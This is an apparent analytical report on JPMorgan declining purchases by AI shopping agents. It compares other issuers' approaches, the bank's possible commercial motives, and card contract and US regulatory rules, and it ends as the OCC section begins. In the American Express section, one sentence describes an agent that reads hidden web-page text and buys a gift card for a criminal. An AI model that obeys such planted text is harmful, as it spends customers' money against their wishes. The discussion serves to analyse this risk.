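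If other large issuers copied JPMorgan, customers would find it harder to switch to another credit card. More of them might give up on agents, but the rest would be left with options that protect them less. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that agents looking for lower costs may send payments through new systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital currencies designed to hold a steady value), which may lack card protections. The association's members earn fees from cards, so they have an interest in making the alternatives sound risky. But if the warning is right, an industry-wide block on agents using credit cards could push some customers toward those systems.

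## What other issuers do instead

AI agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup if the customer allows it. American Express is building a system in which it registers agents and promises to pay for some of their mistakes. In Britain, Lloyds Bank let an agent pay from a bank account under a mandate, an agreement that set the agent's spending limits in advance.

| | Permit (Bank of America, Capital One, Citigroup) | Register and insure (American Express) | Set a mandate (Lloyds) |
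|---|---|---|---|
| Must the bank know the agent? | Not if the agent has the raw card number | Yes | Yes, in the test |
| What limits its spending? | The customer's remaining credit, or the limit on an agentic token | A budget the customer approves | A ceiling per payment and per month |
| Who pays for its errors? | Usually the customer | American Express, under certain conditions | Unsettled |
| What can the customer revoke? | The card number, by replacing the card, or the token | Each instruction, in the app | Probably the mandate |
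| Status in late 2026 | In use | Announced, but not yet working | One test order |

### Banks whose cards agents can use

The Journal's article, which Mint republished, reports in one sentence that agents are using Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup cards "when consumers enable them". That sentence is the only evidence on the three banks, none of which appears to have published a policy on agents and credit cards.

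"Permit" may therefore be too strong a word. Executives at large banks told the Journal that they could hardly detect agents, so a bank may appear to allow them only because it can't tell they are there. Citigroup shows the best sign of having chosen to allow agents. Mastercard named Citigroup's customers among the first who would be able to use Agent Pay, and an agentic token works only if the issuer cooperates. But Citigroup may be less willing to let agents use raw card numbers. Mint reports that some unnamed banks prefer Stripe's Link wallet to customers handing over their card numbers.

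All three banks restrict agents in deposit accounts, but those rules don't settle whether an agent can pay by card at a shop's checkout. According to National Law Review, Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in or transacting "directly within our digital banking platforms". An agent that buys shoes with a Citi card does not enter those platforms. A spokesperson quoted by TechRadar likewise linked the bank's new online terms to customers who share banking credentials or grant access to their accounts. The terms add no liability for customers who use Citigroup's own AI tools.

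Bank of America is limiting AI agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, explained the bank's position on CNBC on 14 October. The bank wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account, and it is working with agents' developers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. If the bank also required this approval for credit cards, it would accept agents that ask before each purchase and object to those that buy on their own.

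The opening terms of Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026) do not extend the deposit restrictions to cards. An account linked to online banking keeps its own agreement, which normally prevails if it conflicts with the online banking agreement. A rule on card purchases by agents would therefore more naturally belong in the credit-card agreement.

Capital One has revealed the least. Mint reports that the bank recently moved to keep agents out of deposit accounts, but discusses its cards only in a sentence that also covers the other two banks.

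Being allowed to use an agent is convenient for customers but gives them little new protection. If the agent orders the wrong size or spends too much, the customer would usually have to pay, just as if they had lent the card to a friend. Customers keep their ordinary rights to dispute theft and charges for undelivered goods.

### American Express's promise to pay

American Express announced a more ambitious plan on 14 April 2026. It released the Agentic Commerce Experiences developer kit, a set of technical specifications for companies that build agents, and promised a benefit called Agent Purchase Protection. The kit's five parts cover registering agents, connecting customers' cards to them, recording what customers want, issuing payment credentials and sharing the contents of the shopping cart.

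American Express has an advantage over JPMorgan here because it acts as issuer, card network and acquirer. It can collect a customer's instructions to an agent itself, use them to approve the charge and consult them in a dispute, whereas JPMorgan depends on Visa or Mastercard to pass them along.

Suppose a customer wants size 9 running shoes for up to $200. The agent sends these instructions to American Express, and the customer proves their identity and approves the instructions. The system then creates an identifier for the instructions and a digital token that carries their main limits. The agent exchanges this token for a payment credential, which it uses at checkout instead of the card number. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the main difference from existing systems is that the issuer learns what the customer authorized before the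 agent tries to buy anything.

In the instructions, a customer can name preferred merchants, set an expiry date or tell the agent to wait until a product is back in stock, according to etailment's *American Express* (2026). The customer can also tell the agent to buy travel insurance only if it has already booked the flights.

Luke Gebb, American Express's head of innovation, told This Week in Fintech that customers will be able to see in the app which agents have their card and which instructions are still open. Cancelling an instruction removes the agent's permission to buy. Each token serves a single instruction, so if someone takes over an agent, the company can stop the fraud and tell where it began, which a stolen card number wouldn't show.

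### What the protection would cover

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out when the company would cover an AI agent's mistaken purchase. The customer must have a US credit card that American Express itself issued. The agent must be registered and connected to the developer kit, and it must send the company the instructions that the customer approved. If the purchase departs from those instructions, the customer must first try to return it, where a return is possible. American Express would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the mistake caused.

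American Express would refund its customers in some of the cases that are hardest on a Chase customer. For example, it would pay if the agent ordered a size 10 instead of the specified size 9 from a shop that refuses returns, or spent $240 against a $200 budget. The shop wouldn't bear the loss either, because American Express promises to shield merchants from chargebacks when the agent made the mistake, according to Mușat (2026).

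The protection may not apply when an agent buys the right shoes at the right price from a convincing fake shop, because the agent has followed its instructions. The customer would instead rely on the ordinary right to dispute goods that never arrive, which the new protection leaves in place.

American Express will treat a purchase as fraud if a criminal takes control of the agent, Mușat reports. That could help a customer whose agent reads hidden text on a web page and buys a gift card for a criminal, a case that federal rules leave unclear. The company would still have to decide whether the hidden text had "compromised" the agent or caused it to make an error. Either way, the customer has a good argument for a refund if the approved instructions the agent sent were for something else.

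The exclusions are easier to trigger. Claims may fail if the instructions are subjective, as in the company's own examples, "best" and "really nice". Laurence Booth, who runs the payments company Trust Payments, raises the same difficulty about "good value" in ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). People often use an agent because they don't know which product they want. A customer who asks for "the best running shoes under $200" could probably claim if the agent spent $240, but probably not if it chose a bad pair for $190.

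The way the company expects to record instructions also has a weakness. Gebb says the agent will typically summarize the request and show the summary to the customer before sending it. If the agent mistakenly writes "size 10" and the customer approves the summary without reading it closely, the purchase matches the record and doesn't count as an error under the terms. The protection therefore works best against mistakes the agent makes after the customer approves the summary.

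The budget may not be a strict limit, either. In April Gebb said that if an agent accidentally overspent, American Express would approve the charge and reimburse the customer later. The framework published in October limits the payment credential based on the customer's instructions, which suggests a stricter check. The company hasn't explained how that framework affects the approach Gebb described. A declined $240 charge is simpler for the customer than a refund claim, which starts with trying to return the purchase.

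### A promise that isn't yet in force

American Express published the full framework for recording instructions on 13 October. According to ABC Money, the company told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that no live integrations existed. The protection requires an agent to send approved instructions through this system, so it seems no purchase could have qualified at that time. American Express says it will offer the protection "in the future". It has not yet published full terms and can change the existing ones at any time.

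The technology investor David Sacks wrote that "Amex is an authorized connection in Muse", which users can limit and revoke, according to Blaze Media (2026). Being able to revoke the connection doesn't insure customers against the agent's mistakes. Sacks was responding to reports about agents in bank accounts, and he didn't specify whether the connection lets Muse make payments or only read account information.

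Purchases by Muse therefore probably aren't covered by the protection yet. A spring 2026 version of American Express's website lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Stripe among the kit's supporters, but not Meta, which may have joined since. Even if it has, Muse would have to be a registered agent and send the customer's approved instructions, and neither Meta nor American Express appears to have announced that Muse meets those conditions.

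The refund promise costs American Express little while agents buy so little. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports Gebb's joke that agentic commerce had produced about as many press releases as transactions. He expects agents to make fewer mistakes over time and customers who trust the protection to spend more on their cards. If he is right, American Express can treat early refunds as a cost of attracting business. The company is betting that he is, but it has not shown what the refunds would cost at scale.

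People do worry about the errors it has chosen. In an August survey of 1,000 US adults by the payments company NMI, 58% feared that an agent would buy the wrong item and 60% feared that it would spend too much, according to etailment.

### The pizza test

In November 2026 an AI agent bought nine mini margherita pizzas from Papa John's in Britain without using a card. The order was placed in the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, where companies test new financial products under the regulator's supervision. Lloyds supplied the bank account and TrueLayer handled the payment. According to Media Drum World, TrueLayer said this was the first time an agent had completed a real customer's purchase from a British shop.

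The agent had no account security details for a thief to steal, and the mandate capped each payment and the monthly total. The monthly cap limits losses from repeated mistakes, which a cap on each payment doesn't. If the limits were £30 per payment and £100 per month (the coverage doesn't give the real amounts), a single payment to a fake shop would lose at most £30, and repeated mistakes would lose at most £100 in a month. An agent with a raw card number and £5,000 of unused credit could spend all of it.

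Such ceilings limit how much an agent can lose, but they don't ensure that it buys the right thing. An agent with a £30 limit can still order nine pizzas when the customer wanted one. Francesco Simoneschi of TrueLayer said existing buyer protection rules would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product. It is unclear from this how those rules would treat a shop that delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

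Customers who pay from a bank account also lose some protection. In Britain, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act can make a credit-card issuer share responsibility with the shop for purchases between £100 and £30,000, but it doesn't cover payments straight from a bank account. The consumer group Which? said it was not yet known whether Section 75 and chargebacks would apply even to card purchases made through an AI platform. The customer may have some claim against the developer instead, because Britain's competition regulator made Meta promise "reasonable skill and care" in its UK terms for Muse.

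Media Drum World doesn't describe how the customer could end the mandate. UK customers can normally ask their bank to withdraw permission for repeated payments like these, which would stop the agent without affecting their cards.

A Chase customer in the United States can't currently copy the arrangement, because JPMorgan lets data-sharing companies such as Plaid pass on information but not move money for agents. The bank could set similar limits on a credit card by accepting agentic tokens, and customers would keep the dispute rights that a bank payment lacks.

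### Whether refusal was the only prudent choice

A bank can refuse raw card numbers and still let agents shop. American Express has much the same worry about unknown software as JPMorgan, but it plans to give payment credentials to agents, though only those it has verified. Visa and Mastercard already offer other issuers tokens that identify the agent, limit its spending and let the customer cancel its access. JPMorgan's caution is therefore easy to defend for raw card numbers, but less so for tokens.

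Waiting is still reasonable. In November 2026, a bank that wanted proven rules on who pays for agents' mistakes had no large, working example to copy. American Express's protection wasn't working by October, and buying nine pizzas can't show how a mandate performs across millions of orders. Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup may be accepting risks they can't detect.

Rivals' experience can't show whether letting agents use cards is safe, because none of these banks appears to have published losses from agents' card purchases. October's reports of agents accessing customers' bank accounts did not establish widespread unauthorized transfers or customer losses either, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. A source familiar with Morgan Stanley, which blocks outside agents, said the bank hadn't seen rogue agents accessing its systems.

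The cost of insuring customers as American Express proposes depends heavily on the missing numbers. A bank would pay an average of roughly *e* × *u* × *v* per purchase, where *e* is the share of purchases with a covered error, *u* is the share of those that the customer can't return and *v* is the average price. If purchases average $100 and customers can't return half of the mistakes, an error rate of 1% would cost the bank 50 cents per purchase, and a rate of 5% would cost $2.50.

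At Mastercard's basic consumer rate, the issuer earns $2.05 on a $100 online purchase. The insurance would use up all of that income at an error rate of 4.1%, before the bank paid for rewards or ordinary fraud. Agents in the *ComboShoppingBench* simulations got about 5% to 7% of individual requirements wrong, so a rate above 4% is plausible. Real customers might return more of the mistaken purchases or never file a claim, which would make the insurance much cheaper. A bank that permits agents without offering the insurance leaves most of this cost with its customers.

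Banks that allow some purchases by agents can also learn from them, as long as they can recognize the agents. JPMorgan could run a small trial with tokens and low spending limits to count errors, returns and disputes at little risk. If it declines every purchase by an agent it recognizes, it learns how often customers try to use agents but not how often the purchases would have gone wrong.

Merchants may collect this evidence before the banks do, although many are turning agents away. United Airlines announced a ban on personal AI assistants on 11 November, so customers can't use one to book a ticket there even if their bank allows it. Delta, Yelp and Kohl's have also blocked outside agents, as has Amazon in its dispute with Muse. Walmart said it would accept authorized agents, and it plans to distinguish their purchases from those customers make themselves. It could then compare how often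 each kind of purchase leads to a return or a disputed charge, at least when the seller is a large, honest shop.

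## Whether the block protects JPMorgan's business

JPMorgan could have a business reason to block AI agents even if they never made a mistake. Agents may reduce what the bank earns from its cards, and customers who shop through Meta or Stripe may deal less with the bank. JPMorgan has never given this motive when discussing cards, and the Journal doesn't attribute it to the bank. The argument for it is based on how credit cards make money and how the bank has handled similar disputes.

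### An agent that chooses the card

Many people with several credit cards pay with the same one out of habit. The consulting firm McKinsey considers cards and deposits "especially exposed" to agents because both depend on that kind of inertia, according to SME Finance Forum's *Agentic AI's disruption of retail and SME banking*. In an example from McKinsey's *The end of inertia*, a traveler asks an agent to book a week in Paris and pay with whichever card gives the best rewards. The banks that issued the traveler's other cards would earn nothing from the trip.

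Agents may also make rewards more expensive for issuers, which save money when customers forget to use a travel credit or pay with the wrong card. The industry calls these unclaimed benefits "breakage". According to nextbigwhat's *AI agents threaten credit card 'breakage models' by optimizing rewards* (2026), Mahmoud Abdelkader, who runs the payments-data company VGS, argues that agents could undermine reward programs by reading all the terms and always using the best card. The Journal's report, republished as Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, mentions a similar concern that "points gaming" could make premium cards cost banks more.

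Suppose a Chase card has a $95 annual fee and pays 4% rewards on travel and restaurants and 1% on everything else. The customer also has another bank's card that pays 2% on everything. They spend $20,000 a year, including $5,000 on travel and restaurants, and JPMorgan earns an average interchange fee of 2.5%. The numbers are invented, but 2.5% is within the range of published rates for premium cards.

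| How the customer uses the Chase card | Interchange fees | Annual fee | Cost of rewards | Left for JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For everything, claiming 80% of the rewards | $500 | $95 | $280 | $315 |
| For everything, with an agent claiming all the rewards | $500 | $95 | $350 | $245 |
| Only for travel and restaurants, with an agent claiming all the rewards | $125 | $95 | $200 | $20 |

In this example, collecting every reward costs JPMorgan $70 a year, and moving the other purchases to the rival card costs it another $225. The customer's total rewards rise from $280 to $500. These figures exclude interest, fraud losses and the cost of running the account.

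The card block does little to prevent this. A customer can tell a chatbot which cards they have, ask which one to use and then make the purchase themselves. People already ask for similar advice. Among the specific money-management tasks in PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice*, comparing financial products had the broadest reach across generations. An agent that redeems points usually has to log in to the bank's website, which falls under the separate block on account access.

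Blocking every purchase by an agent also stops the profitable ones. In the example, JPMorgan loses $15 on each $1,000 of travel, because it pays $40 in rewards and earns $25 in interchange fees, but it makes $15 on each $1,000 of shoes. Refusing all purchases would raise its profit only if more than half the spending would have earned the 4% rewards rate. If the agent buys the shoes with the rival card instead, the block causes the loss of profitable spending that JPMorgan supposedly fears.

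Agents could also reduce the interest card issuers earn. *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium* suggests that agents could apply for new cards and move a customer's debt before a promotional rate expires. But a block on shopping wouldn't stop that either, because another bank can pay off a Chase balance without any purchase on the Chase card.

### Companies between the bank and its customer

A customer who shops through Muse may choose a Chase card when setting up the agent and not think about the bank again until the bill arrives. Banks already face this problem with Credit Karma, Intuit's marketplace that matches people with cards and loans. Oliver Wyman's *Will AI agents separate banks from their customers?* notes that Credit Karma has the direct relationship with the customer, and predicts that such marketplaces and ChatGPT will seek payment for sending customers to banks. Stripe's Link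 wallet could gain a similar position in shopping.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is betting that its agent, Muse, can drive commerce and advertising, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Puts All Its AI Eggs in the Muse Basket* (2026). Meta could earn money from Muse by charging a fee on each transaction. Eight in ten merchants already expect to pay commissions on agents' sales, according to survey data in PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales*.

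If shops paid such a fee, JPMorgan would still collect its full interchange fee. The bank would face a greater risk if Meta could steer purchases from one card to another, because Meta could then ask issuers to pay to be the default card. A charge of 0.5% would take 50 cents from the roughly $2 an issuer earns on a $100 purchase with a basic card.

But JPMorgan's treatment of Stripe doesn't fit this explanation well. The bank lets one-time virtual cards through but has been slow to accept agentic tokens, which would tell it more about each purchase. If it mainly wanted to stop other companies from coming between it and its customers, it would have more reason to block the virtual cards than the tokens, assuming it can recognize the cards.

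Blocking agents could also make it harder to keep customers. The consulting firm Bain advises issuers to make their cards' benefits readable to AI while an agent is still comparing products, because checkout is often too late. An agent can't favor a card for rewards it can't read, and it has even more reason to use another card if its Chase charges keep failing.

JPMorgan's size also gives it bargaining power. *JPMorgan Says AI Shopping Still Faces Major Trust Issues* (Allen, 2026) reports that the payments consultant Richard Crone considers the bank the industry's most significant opportunity in agent shopping. Muse will disappoint many people if it doesn't work with cards from the largest US issuer, so Meta and Stripe have a reason to negotiate. A temporary block could win JPMorgan more data, a fee or a promise to cover losses, even if a permanent one would drive customers away. Winning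 such terms is a more convincing commercial motive than keeping agents out forever, and it resembles what the bank did to data companies in 2025.

### The fight over customer data

Apps such as Venmo and Robinhood use customers' bank data to help people send, receive and invest money. Many get the data through data-sharing companies known as aggregators, such as Plaid. The apps typically got it for free until JPMorgan told them to pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*.

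JPMorgan argued that the aggregators were overloading its systems. According to an internal memo cited in Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position*, it received 1.89 billion data requests in June 2025, and customers initiated only 13% of them. Plaid made 57% of the requests. JPMorgan's planned charges could have cost Plaid $300 million a year, according to Al Bayan's *«جيه بي مورغان» يتهم شركات التكنولوجيا المالية بالضغط على أنظمته*. That would have been a little over 2 cents per request at June's pace.

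Alex Rampell of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bank wanted to destroy competition rather than raise revenue, and predicted that other banks would copy it if it succeeded. His firm invests in financial start-ups, so it had an interest in keeping the data free. One start-up estimated that access would cost more than its revenue over ten years, according to Trend's *JPMorgan Chase pripravuje novinku. Má potenciál paralyzovať krypto a fintech startupy*.

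JPMorganChase (2025) announced on 16 September that it had ended its dispute with Plaid by renewing their data agreement, and that customers could keep using their apps. Advisor Perspectives reports that the agreement set prices for access. JPMorgan had objected to the number of requests and then accepted them for a fee, which suggests money was at least part of the issue. But charging for each request can also reduce unnecessary ones, so the fee doesn't prove JPMorgan's complaint about its systems was false.

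Dimon wrote in his 2024 letter to shareholders that outside companies should pay to use the banking system and "payment rails", use customers' data only as customers had authorized, and be liable for the risks they create. He could easily make the same demands of Meta. But charging for access would be harder to justify for card purchases, because JPMorgan already earns an interchange fee on each one. Demanding that Meta cover the cost of Muse's mistakes would fit the precedent better.

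### Fears about deposits

Some commentators attribute the banks' restrictions to the threat agents pose to deposits. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move money from checking accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, according to National Law Review. On a $10,000 balance, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. Banks rely on low-interest deposits to fund their loans, and by one estimate the shift could cost them $47 billion a year. Bank stocks came under pressure in September when Muse topped the download charts, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

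This gives JPMorgan a strong commercial reason to keep agents out of bank accounts, but not to decline their credit-card purchases, which don't involve a customer's savings. People who let Muse buy shoes might later trust it with their savings, but JPMorgan's account block would still keep Muse out of their accounts.

JPMorgan is testing its own version of what Slok described. Its Smart Cash tool forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, and the bank began a small pilot in the fall of 2026. PYMNTS notes that JPMorgan was building the tool while refusing to let outside agents move money. JPMorgan therefore accepts software that moves deposits, but would rather supply it. Doing so helps the bank keep the deposits and the customer, but also lets it control the software's limits. Like the account block, Smart Cash provides little evidence about credit cards.

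### JPMorgan's own travel agent

The bank's travel plans overlap more directly with shopping agents. Marianne Lake, who heads JPMorgan's consumer bank, said it would test an AI travel agent with customers before the end of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI ambitions hinge on a familiar banking asset*. The agent is meant to help with flights, hotels, itineraries, changes and disputes. EMARKETER expects it to strengthen the bank's ties with younger customers, who treat travel as a priority.

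JPMorgan would compete with Muse for some bookings. A customer who planned a trip with the bank's agent would probably pay with a Chase card, whereas Muse might suggest another bank's. Blocking Muse from using Chase cards would therefore help the bank's agent, at least with customers who didn't want to switch cards.

But a bank can have good reasons to trust its own agent more. JPMorgan can record what the customer asked its agent for, limit what the agent may buy and shut it down if something goes wrong. It can't reliably do any of this with an outside agent that holds a raw card number. JPMorgan would have a harder time defending its preference for its own travel agent if it refused an outside agent that offered the same records and limits.

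### What refusing purchases costs

Each purchase that JPMorgan declines costs it an interchange fee, unless the customer uses the same card without the agent or pays through Stripe's virtual card. The lost fees are tiny today because agents buy so little. If agents accounted for 1% of current spending on JPMorgan's cards, they would spend about $5.4 billion a quarter. At an average fee of 2%, the bank would earn about $108 million a quarter on that, before paying for rewards.

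JPMorgan may lose more from customers who switch cards. Someone who finds that Muse rejects their Chase card may save a Citi card instead and leave it there for years. According to Mint, banks and payments companies worry about being left behind if they choose the wrong technology or move too slowly.

American Express has much to lose from agents that exploit rewards. It earned a record $10 billion in card fees in 2025, and 70% of its new accounts that year were for cards with a fee. Its chief executive, Stephen Squeri, nevertheless says the company can thrive alongside agents, and it is making benefits such as hotel and restaurant bookings easier for agents to find and use, according to The Daily Upside's *Why American Express Doesn't Fear an Agentic AI Shop-ocalypse*. Squeri was writing to shareholders, so he had reason to sound confident, but his company's plans show that an issuer that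 depends on premium cards can still see agents as a source of business.

JPMorgan also can't slow agents much on its own while they can use rival banks' cards. Delaying them for purely commercial reasons would therefore make more sense if other large issuers joined in, or if JPMorgan expected to reach a deal with the agents' developers before many customers switched to those cards.

### The part of JPMorgan that works for shops

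J.P. Morgan Payments, which processes card payments for merchants, is preparing for the kind of purchases that JPMorgan's card-issuing business refuses. It partnered with the commerce-software company Mirakl on shopping by AI agents. PYMNTS's *J P Morgan Payments news and trends* dates the partnership to 10 March 2026. In November it joined Agentic Ready, Visa's program for testing agents' purchases. Visa announced the program's expansion on 17 November, four days after the Journal's report, and later reissued the announcement to add J.P. Morgan Payments.

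The two companies are testing how agentic tokens and the signals that identify an agent pass between the merchant, its acquirer and the network. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan's merchant services, said the bank has to take part in "all viable approaches" so it can give clients unbiased advice.

This makes it hard to argue that JPMorgan as a whole wants agents to fail. But it is weaker evidence about the credit-card business, which earns money differently from the merchant business. When an agent uses a Citi card to buy shoes from a shop that uses J.P. Morgan Payments, JPMorgan earns a processing fee without lending the customer any money. The merchant business can therefore welcome a purchase that the card business would decline, whether over fraud or rewards.

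Executives in the merchant business had raised concerns about agents well before the Journal's report. In American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*, Prashant Sharma, who works on identity systems in that business, said the bank had been "pretty quiet" because it wanted to know what was real and how new protocols would affect merchants and consumers. He expected fully autonomous purchases to appear first on merchants' websites, through the merchants' own agents. According to Allen's account of the interview, Sharma also wanted assurance that agents "are not hallucinating", and expected customers to call their bank first when a purchase went wrong.

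Lozanoff gave an example of the problem in Tearsheet's *J.P. Morgan Payments' Michael Lozanoff on why agentic commerce can't scale without*. A customer tells an agent to reorder office supplies, but the usual item is out of stock. The agent buys a more expensive one because it puts availability ahead of price. The agent can complete the order, but nobody has set rules for what it should do in that case. Lozanoff called for common standards on how agents identify themselves and on risk, data sharing and liability. He acknowledged there were no "clean answers" yet on who should pay for an unwanted purchase.

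These remarks are some of the best evidence that the bank's safety concerns are sincere. Both men work for the part of JPMorgan that profits when more shops accept purchases made by agents, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the risks. Their concerns are consistent with a block on raw card numbers but don't explain why JPMorgan has been slow to accept agentic tokens.

### Habit may do more than the block

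In *Meta's AI bot won't revolutionise your finances*, Paul J. Davies calls US credit cards a "perfect front line" in the contest between banks and AI companies, because reward programs are an obvious first use for a financial agent. But he expects caution and inertia to be hard to overcome. Some cardholders already spend hours maximizing their air miles or cash back, but many don't bother.

People who already collect every reward cost JPMorgan about the same with an AI agent as without one. The bank would lose more if customers who now ignore their rewards began using agents, but they may be the slowest to start. *Consumers Ask AI Twice* reports that in September 2026, 22.5% of consumers had used generative AI to manage money in the past year, little changed from a year earlier. Among the heaviest users of AI, the share was nearly eight in ten.

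People are also cautious about letting an agent pay. PYMNTS reports that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent arranges a $300 purchase. This preference would limit an agent's power to switch cards, but these consumers might still let an agent pay, since they could save a chosen card in advance instead of picking one for each purchase.

Survey answers about AI shopping agents depend heavily on what people would have to give up. In PYMNTS's *Holiday Retail's AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy*, 24% of respondents would let an agent shop and buy for them, but only 14% would let an AI app store their card. The share willing to let an agent make a purchase on its own was just 6% in the study that asked merchants about commissions. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI began retiring ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in March 2026, about six months after launch, because the feature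 had largely failed to attract users.

People can also keep their shopping habits when they do use agents. PYMNTS's *From Prompt to Purchase*, which surveyed 2,191 US consumers in August 2026, found that about 60% of those who shopped with AI made their latest AI-assisted purchase on Amazon. When the product, price, shipping and returns were the same, 40% would send an autonomous assistant to a large marketplace. If people are as loyal to their usual card as to their usual shop, many will tell an agent to keep using that card.

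Customers' inertia therefore weakens the commercial case for a block. JPMorgan is the largest US issuer, so it has the most to gain if agents keep using the card a customer already prefers. Blocking those agents gives customers a reason to try another card, which many would otherwise never do.

### Telling the motives apart

Safety and profit could both be reasons for the block. If an agent pays a fake shop and JPMorgan has to refund the customer, the bank may lose money if it can't recover the refund. Cybernews reports that Dimon called outside agents inside the company "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". He was talking about account access, but both concerns could plausibly apply to cards too.

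JPMorgan's travel agent may offer the clearest comparison. Suppose the bank requires its own agent to ask for approval, follow a spending limit and keep a record of the customer's instructions. If Muse meets the same conditions and JPMorgan still declines its purchases, the bank will appear to be protecting its own product. Accepting those purchases would make its safety explanation much more convincing.

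The pattern of declined charges would also help show whether the bank is worried about fraud or rewards. If it were worried about fraud, it would decline more purchases from unfamiliar shops and from agents with high dispute rates, whereas a worry about rewards would lead it to decline more purchases that earn 4% than 1%, even from shops with few problems. JPMorgan has the data for this comparison but hasn't published it.

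The terms of any agreement that ends the block will also help show JPMorgan's motive. If the bank accepts Muse once Meta proves the agent's identity and attaches the customer's spending limit to each purchase, safety was probably the main obstacle. If it accepts the same raw card numbers in return for a fee, the main obstacle was probably money. A promise by Meta to pay for Muse's mistakes would be harder to interpret, because it would both protect customers and save JPMorgan money.

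## A bank's freedom to refuse, and what regulators ask

A customer who wants an AI agent to shop with their Chase card probably has no legal right to make JPMorgan approve the purchase. The card contract gives the bank wide discretion to decline charges, and no federal rule in force in late 2026 appears to limit that discretion for purchases by agents. Regulators don't appear to have told JPMorgan to block agents from using cards.

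### What the contract allows

Chase's cardmember agreement lets the bank decline transactions "for any reason", and lists operational matters, default and suspected fraud only as examples. The agreement also lets customers use the account to buy goods and services. A customer could therefore argue that buying shoes through an agent is an ordinary use of the card, but the bank could still decline the purchase.

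Under the agreement, the bank accepts no responsibility for losses from a declined transaction. If an agent finds a $300 flight, JPMorgan declines the charge, and the fare rises to $380 before the customer can book it another way, the customer pays the extra $80.

A customer who objects has little leverage. JPMorgan can cut the credit limit at any time, and it sometimes closes accounts for its own business needs, not because of anything the customer did. It can also treat a breach of the customer's other agreements with the bank as a default, close the account and demand the whole balance at once. JPMorgan could try to do this to someone who gave Muse a card number, citing the confidentiality rule in its Digital Services Agreement. The Journal doesn't report that it has.

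Even so, the card agreement can't override the law. For example, a bank can't decline purchases because of a customer's race. A customer would need a law or network rule that similarly protects the choice to shop through software to challenge the block.

### Network rules and unfair practices

The card networks' best-known acceptance rule has traditionally required a shop that takes a network's credit cards to take them from every issuer. Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have announced a similar rule requiring issuers to approve agents' purchases, and the issuer still makes the final decision when an agent uses either network's agentic tokens.

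The networks could add such a duty. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association suggested that the industry develop private rules for agents' developers, shops and banks, because new laws seemed unlikely soon. The networks have gone beyond federal law before, for instance by promising that cardholders won't pay for unauthorized transactions. A network rule could require issuers to accept any registered agent that stays within a confirmed spending limit. But the networks want to keep JPMorgan's business, which makes it harder for them to impose a rule the bank opposes.

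Federal law separately forbids banks from treating consumers unfairly, deceptively or abusively. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The card block would be hard to challenge as unfair. Customers can avoid most of the harm by typing in the card number themselves or giving the agent another bank's card, and JPMorgan could cite fraud prevention as a benefit.

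A claim of deception would be stronger if JPMorgan advertised that a card worked with Muse and then declined Muse's purchases. In *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, the law firm Hunton advises banks to state their rules for agents in plain language where customers will notice them, partly because of the law on deception. JPMorgan hasn't published a clear policy on agents and credit cards, so some customers may learn of the block only when a purchase fails.

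If several large issuers agreed with one another to reject agents, antitrust law could also apply. The Journal reports no such agreement, and agents can still use cards from three of JPMorgan's largest rivals.

### A right to data is not a right to pay

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give customers information about their accounts on request, under rules written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* describes the rule it released in October 2024, which would require banks and credit-card issuers to share this data electronically with customers and with companies that customers authorize.

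CFPB's *§ 1033.211 Covered data* lists the data banks would have to provide, including at least 24 months of transactions, the account balance, the credit limit and the terms of any rewards program. For a checking account, a bank would also have to provide details for starting a payment, such as the account and routing numbers. For a credit card, it would have to provide only a shortened card number or another identifier, and an agent can't pay a shop with just the last four digits of a card.

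Suppose an agent could read this data for a customer's Chase card and a rival card. It could work out that the Chase card pays 4% rewards on a restaurant bill and has $3,000 of credit left. The rule would help the agent choose the Chase card, but JPMorgan could still decline the charge.

The part of the rule that comes closest to protecting agents' payments applies to bank accounts. It lets a bank share a substitute account number, as long as the bank doesn't use the substitution as a pretext to restrict competition. No similar provision covers credit card payments.

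The rule wasn't being enforced in late 2026. Bank trade groups sued the day the CFPB released it, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. According to Hunton, the largest banks' compliance date of 1 April 2026 passed without effect. The CFPB had already begun reconsidering the rule in August 2025, asking whether banks could charge for data and who could request it as a customer's "representative". A broad definition of that word might let an agent's developer request a customer's data.

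By early August 2026 the CFPB had sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). Such reviews normally take no more than 90 days, but the CFPB apparently still hadn't published the proposal by early December. Publication would open a public comment period, so a final rule would take longer.

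### The OCC's framework

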